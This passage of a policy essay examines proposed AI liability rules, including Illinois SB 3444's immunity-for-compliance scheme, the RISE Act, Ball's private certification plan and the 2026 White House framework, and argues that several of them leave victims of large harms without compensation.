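OpenAI backed the clearest American attempt to limit liability in return for compliance. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on the model's risks at release.

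A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm also had to result from the model either helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Ordinary law would still have governed a cyberattack that a criminal directed step by step.

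The conditions set no minimum level of safety. A developer had to describe how it tested for danger, but the bill did not require any particular test or result. The developer also had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could apparently have answered that it wouldn't. It could also qualify for immunity by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, as long as it had a similar protocol. Complying with a similar framework in another state was also enough, so a developer that already followed California's law might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything else.

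The threshold would also have given victims of the largest disasters the fewest rights. Victims could have sued the developer for negligence if an agent acting alone injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100. The ARCH Act has a similar threshold, but victims' claims become easier to win above it.

One warehouse accident would have fallen far below the threshold. If the same accident had happened at a thousand warehouses, a court might have decided that the agents had acted without meaningful human intervention and that the $10 billion of losses counted as damage to property rights. The truckers could then have sued the small software companies but not the rich developer, because SB 3444 protected only companies that train frontier models. The bill contained no fund like the one set up for injured children when vaccine makers gained their protection in 1986.

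An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. It had already urged California's governor to recognize outside standards in a way similar to the bill (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A company that faces fifty sets of state rules can reasonably complain about duplicate paperwork. That complaint supports accepting one safety report in every state, which a legislature could do without removing anyone's right to sue.

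Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that victims would find it very hard to prove that a developer had caused harm intentionally, and Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Their criticism seems right about this bill, because developers would have given up so little in exchange. Senators extended the bill's committee deadline three times, and it returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic then supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House 110 to 0.

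### Protection for professional tools and for misuse

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers a narrower case. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over mistakes its AI makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical details of the model and explain its known limits to these professionals, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. Congress has not passed the bill.

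The case for the RISE Act is that a doctor knows the patient, can check the AI's answer and usually carries malpractice insurance. It resembles the argument in The Regulatory Review that a brokerage can prevent its own violations more cheaply than an AI provider can. But suppose an AI tool misses a tumor that the doctor could not reasonably have spotted, and the patient loses $3 million. The doctor owes nothing because he or she was careful, and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the whole loss. The developer might also be able to fix the fault for every hospital at once, while each doctor can only check one scan at a time.

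Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asks more of developers. Government would authorize several private bodies to certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse but remain liable when their own models malfunctioned. Ball would also withhold the protection from a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

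Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with AI, and wants private bodies to compete so that people can learn which methods work. He would examine the whole company instead of setting a size threshold for models, because companies constantly update their models and a threshold soon becomes outdated. A private body could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly. The supply of qualified assessors may be growing. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors in September 2026.

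Developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball would have the government oversee the bodies to prevent this, but the officials would then need much of the expertise that he thinks they lack. His plan is still considerably better than SB 3444, because someone outside the company would check its work. But under his plan, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to shut down a power grid, the victims could sue only the criminal, who would have almost no money to compensate them.

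### The White House recommendation

On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* (Tran, 2026) reports that the framework recommends barring states from making developers pay when someone else breaks the law with their models. Developers would not need certification to receive this protection. The framework also asks Congress for one national standard that would override state laws on AI development, but states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The framework has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

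Supporters say that conflicting state laws make American companies less competitive. Not holding developers liable for misuse also follows a familiar principle. The maker of an ordinary kitchen knife doesn't pay for a stabbing, but an AI developer can do more than a knife maker to prevent misuse. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch how customers use it and close a criminal's account. A developer that owes nothing for misuse has less reason to spend money on these measures.

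The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with what the administration's allies said six months later. In September, Sacks warned developers about their liability for enabling a cyberattack. But a cyberattack is usually a third party's unlawful use of a model, and product liability is mostly state law, so Congress would remove much of the threat he was relying on to make regulation unnecessary if it adopted the recommendation. The lawyer Charlie Bullock told Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) that a December 2025 executive order had assigned Sacks and another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, to prepare the framework.

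The remaining threat of liability would depend on where courts draw the line between faulty design and misuse. In the power grid case, the victims would argue that the developer had designed weak safeguards, and the developer would argue that it was being blamed for the criminal's act. Tran thinks courts can probably handle such disputes with existing rules on foreseeable misuse, but expects the line to become harder to draw as users shape a system's behavior over long conversations.

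She expects the effect to appear first in state legislatures. A narrow duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbot operators have a plan for users in crisis, would probably survive. Developers could more easily attack a duty to keep monitoring a model and adapting its safeguards, by arguing that it makes them liable for what users do, so states might avoid writing one.
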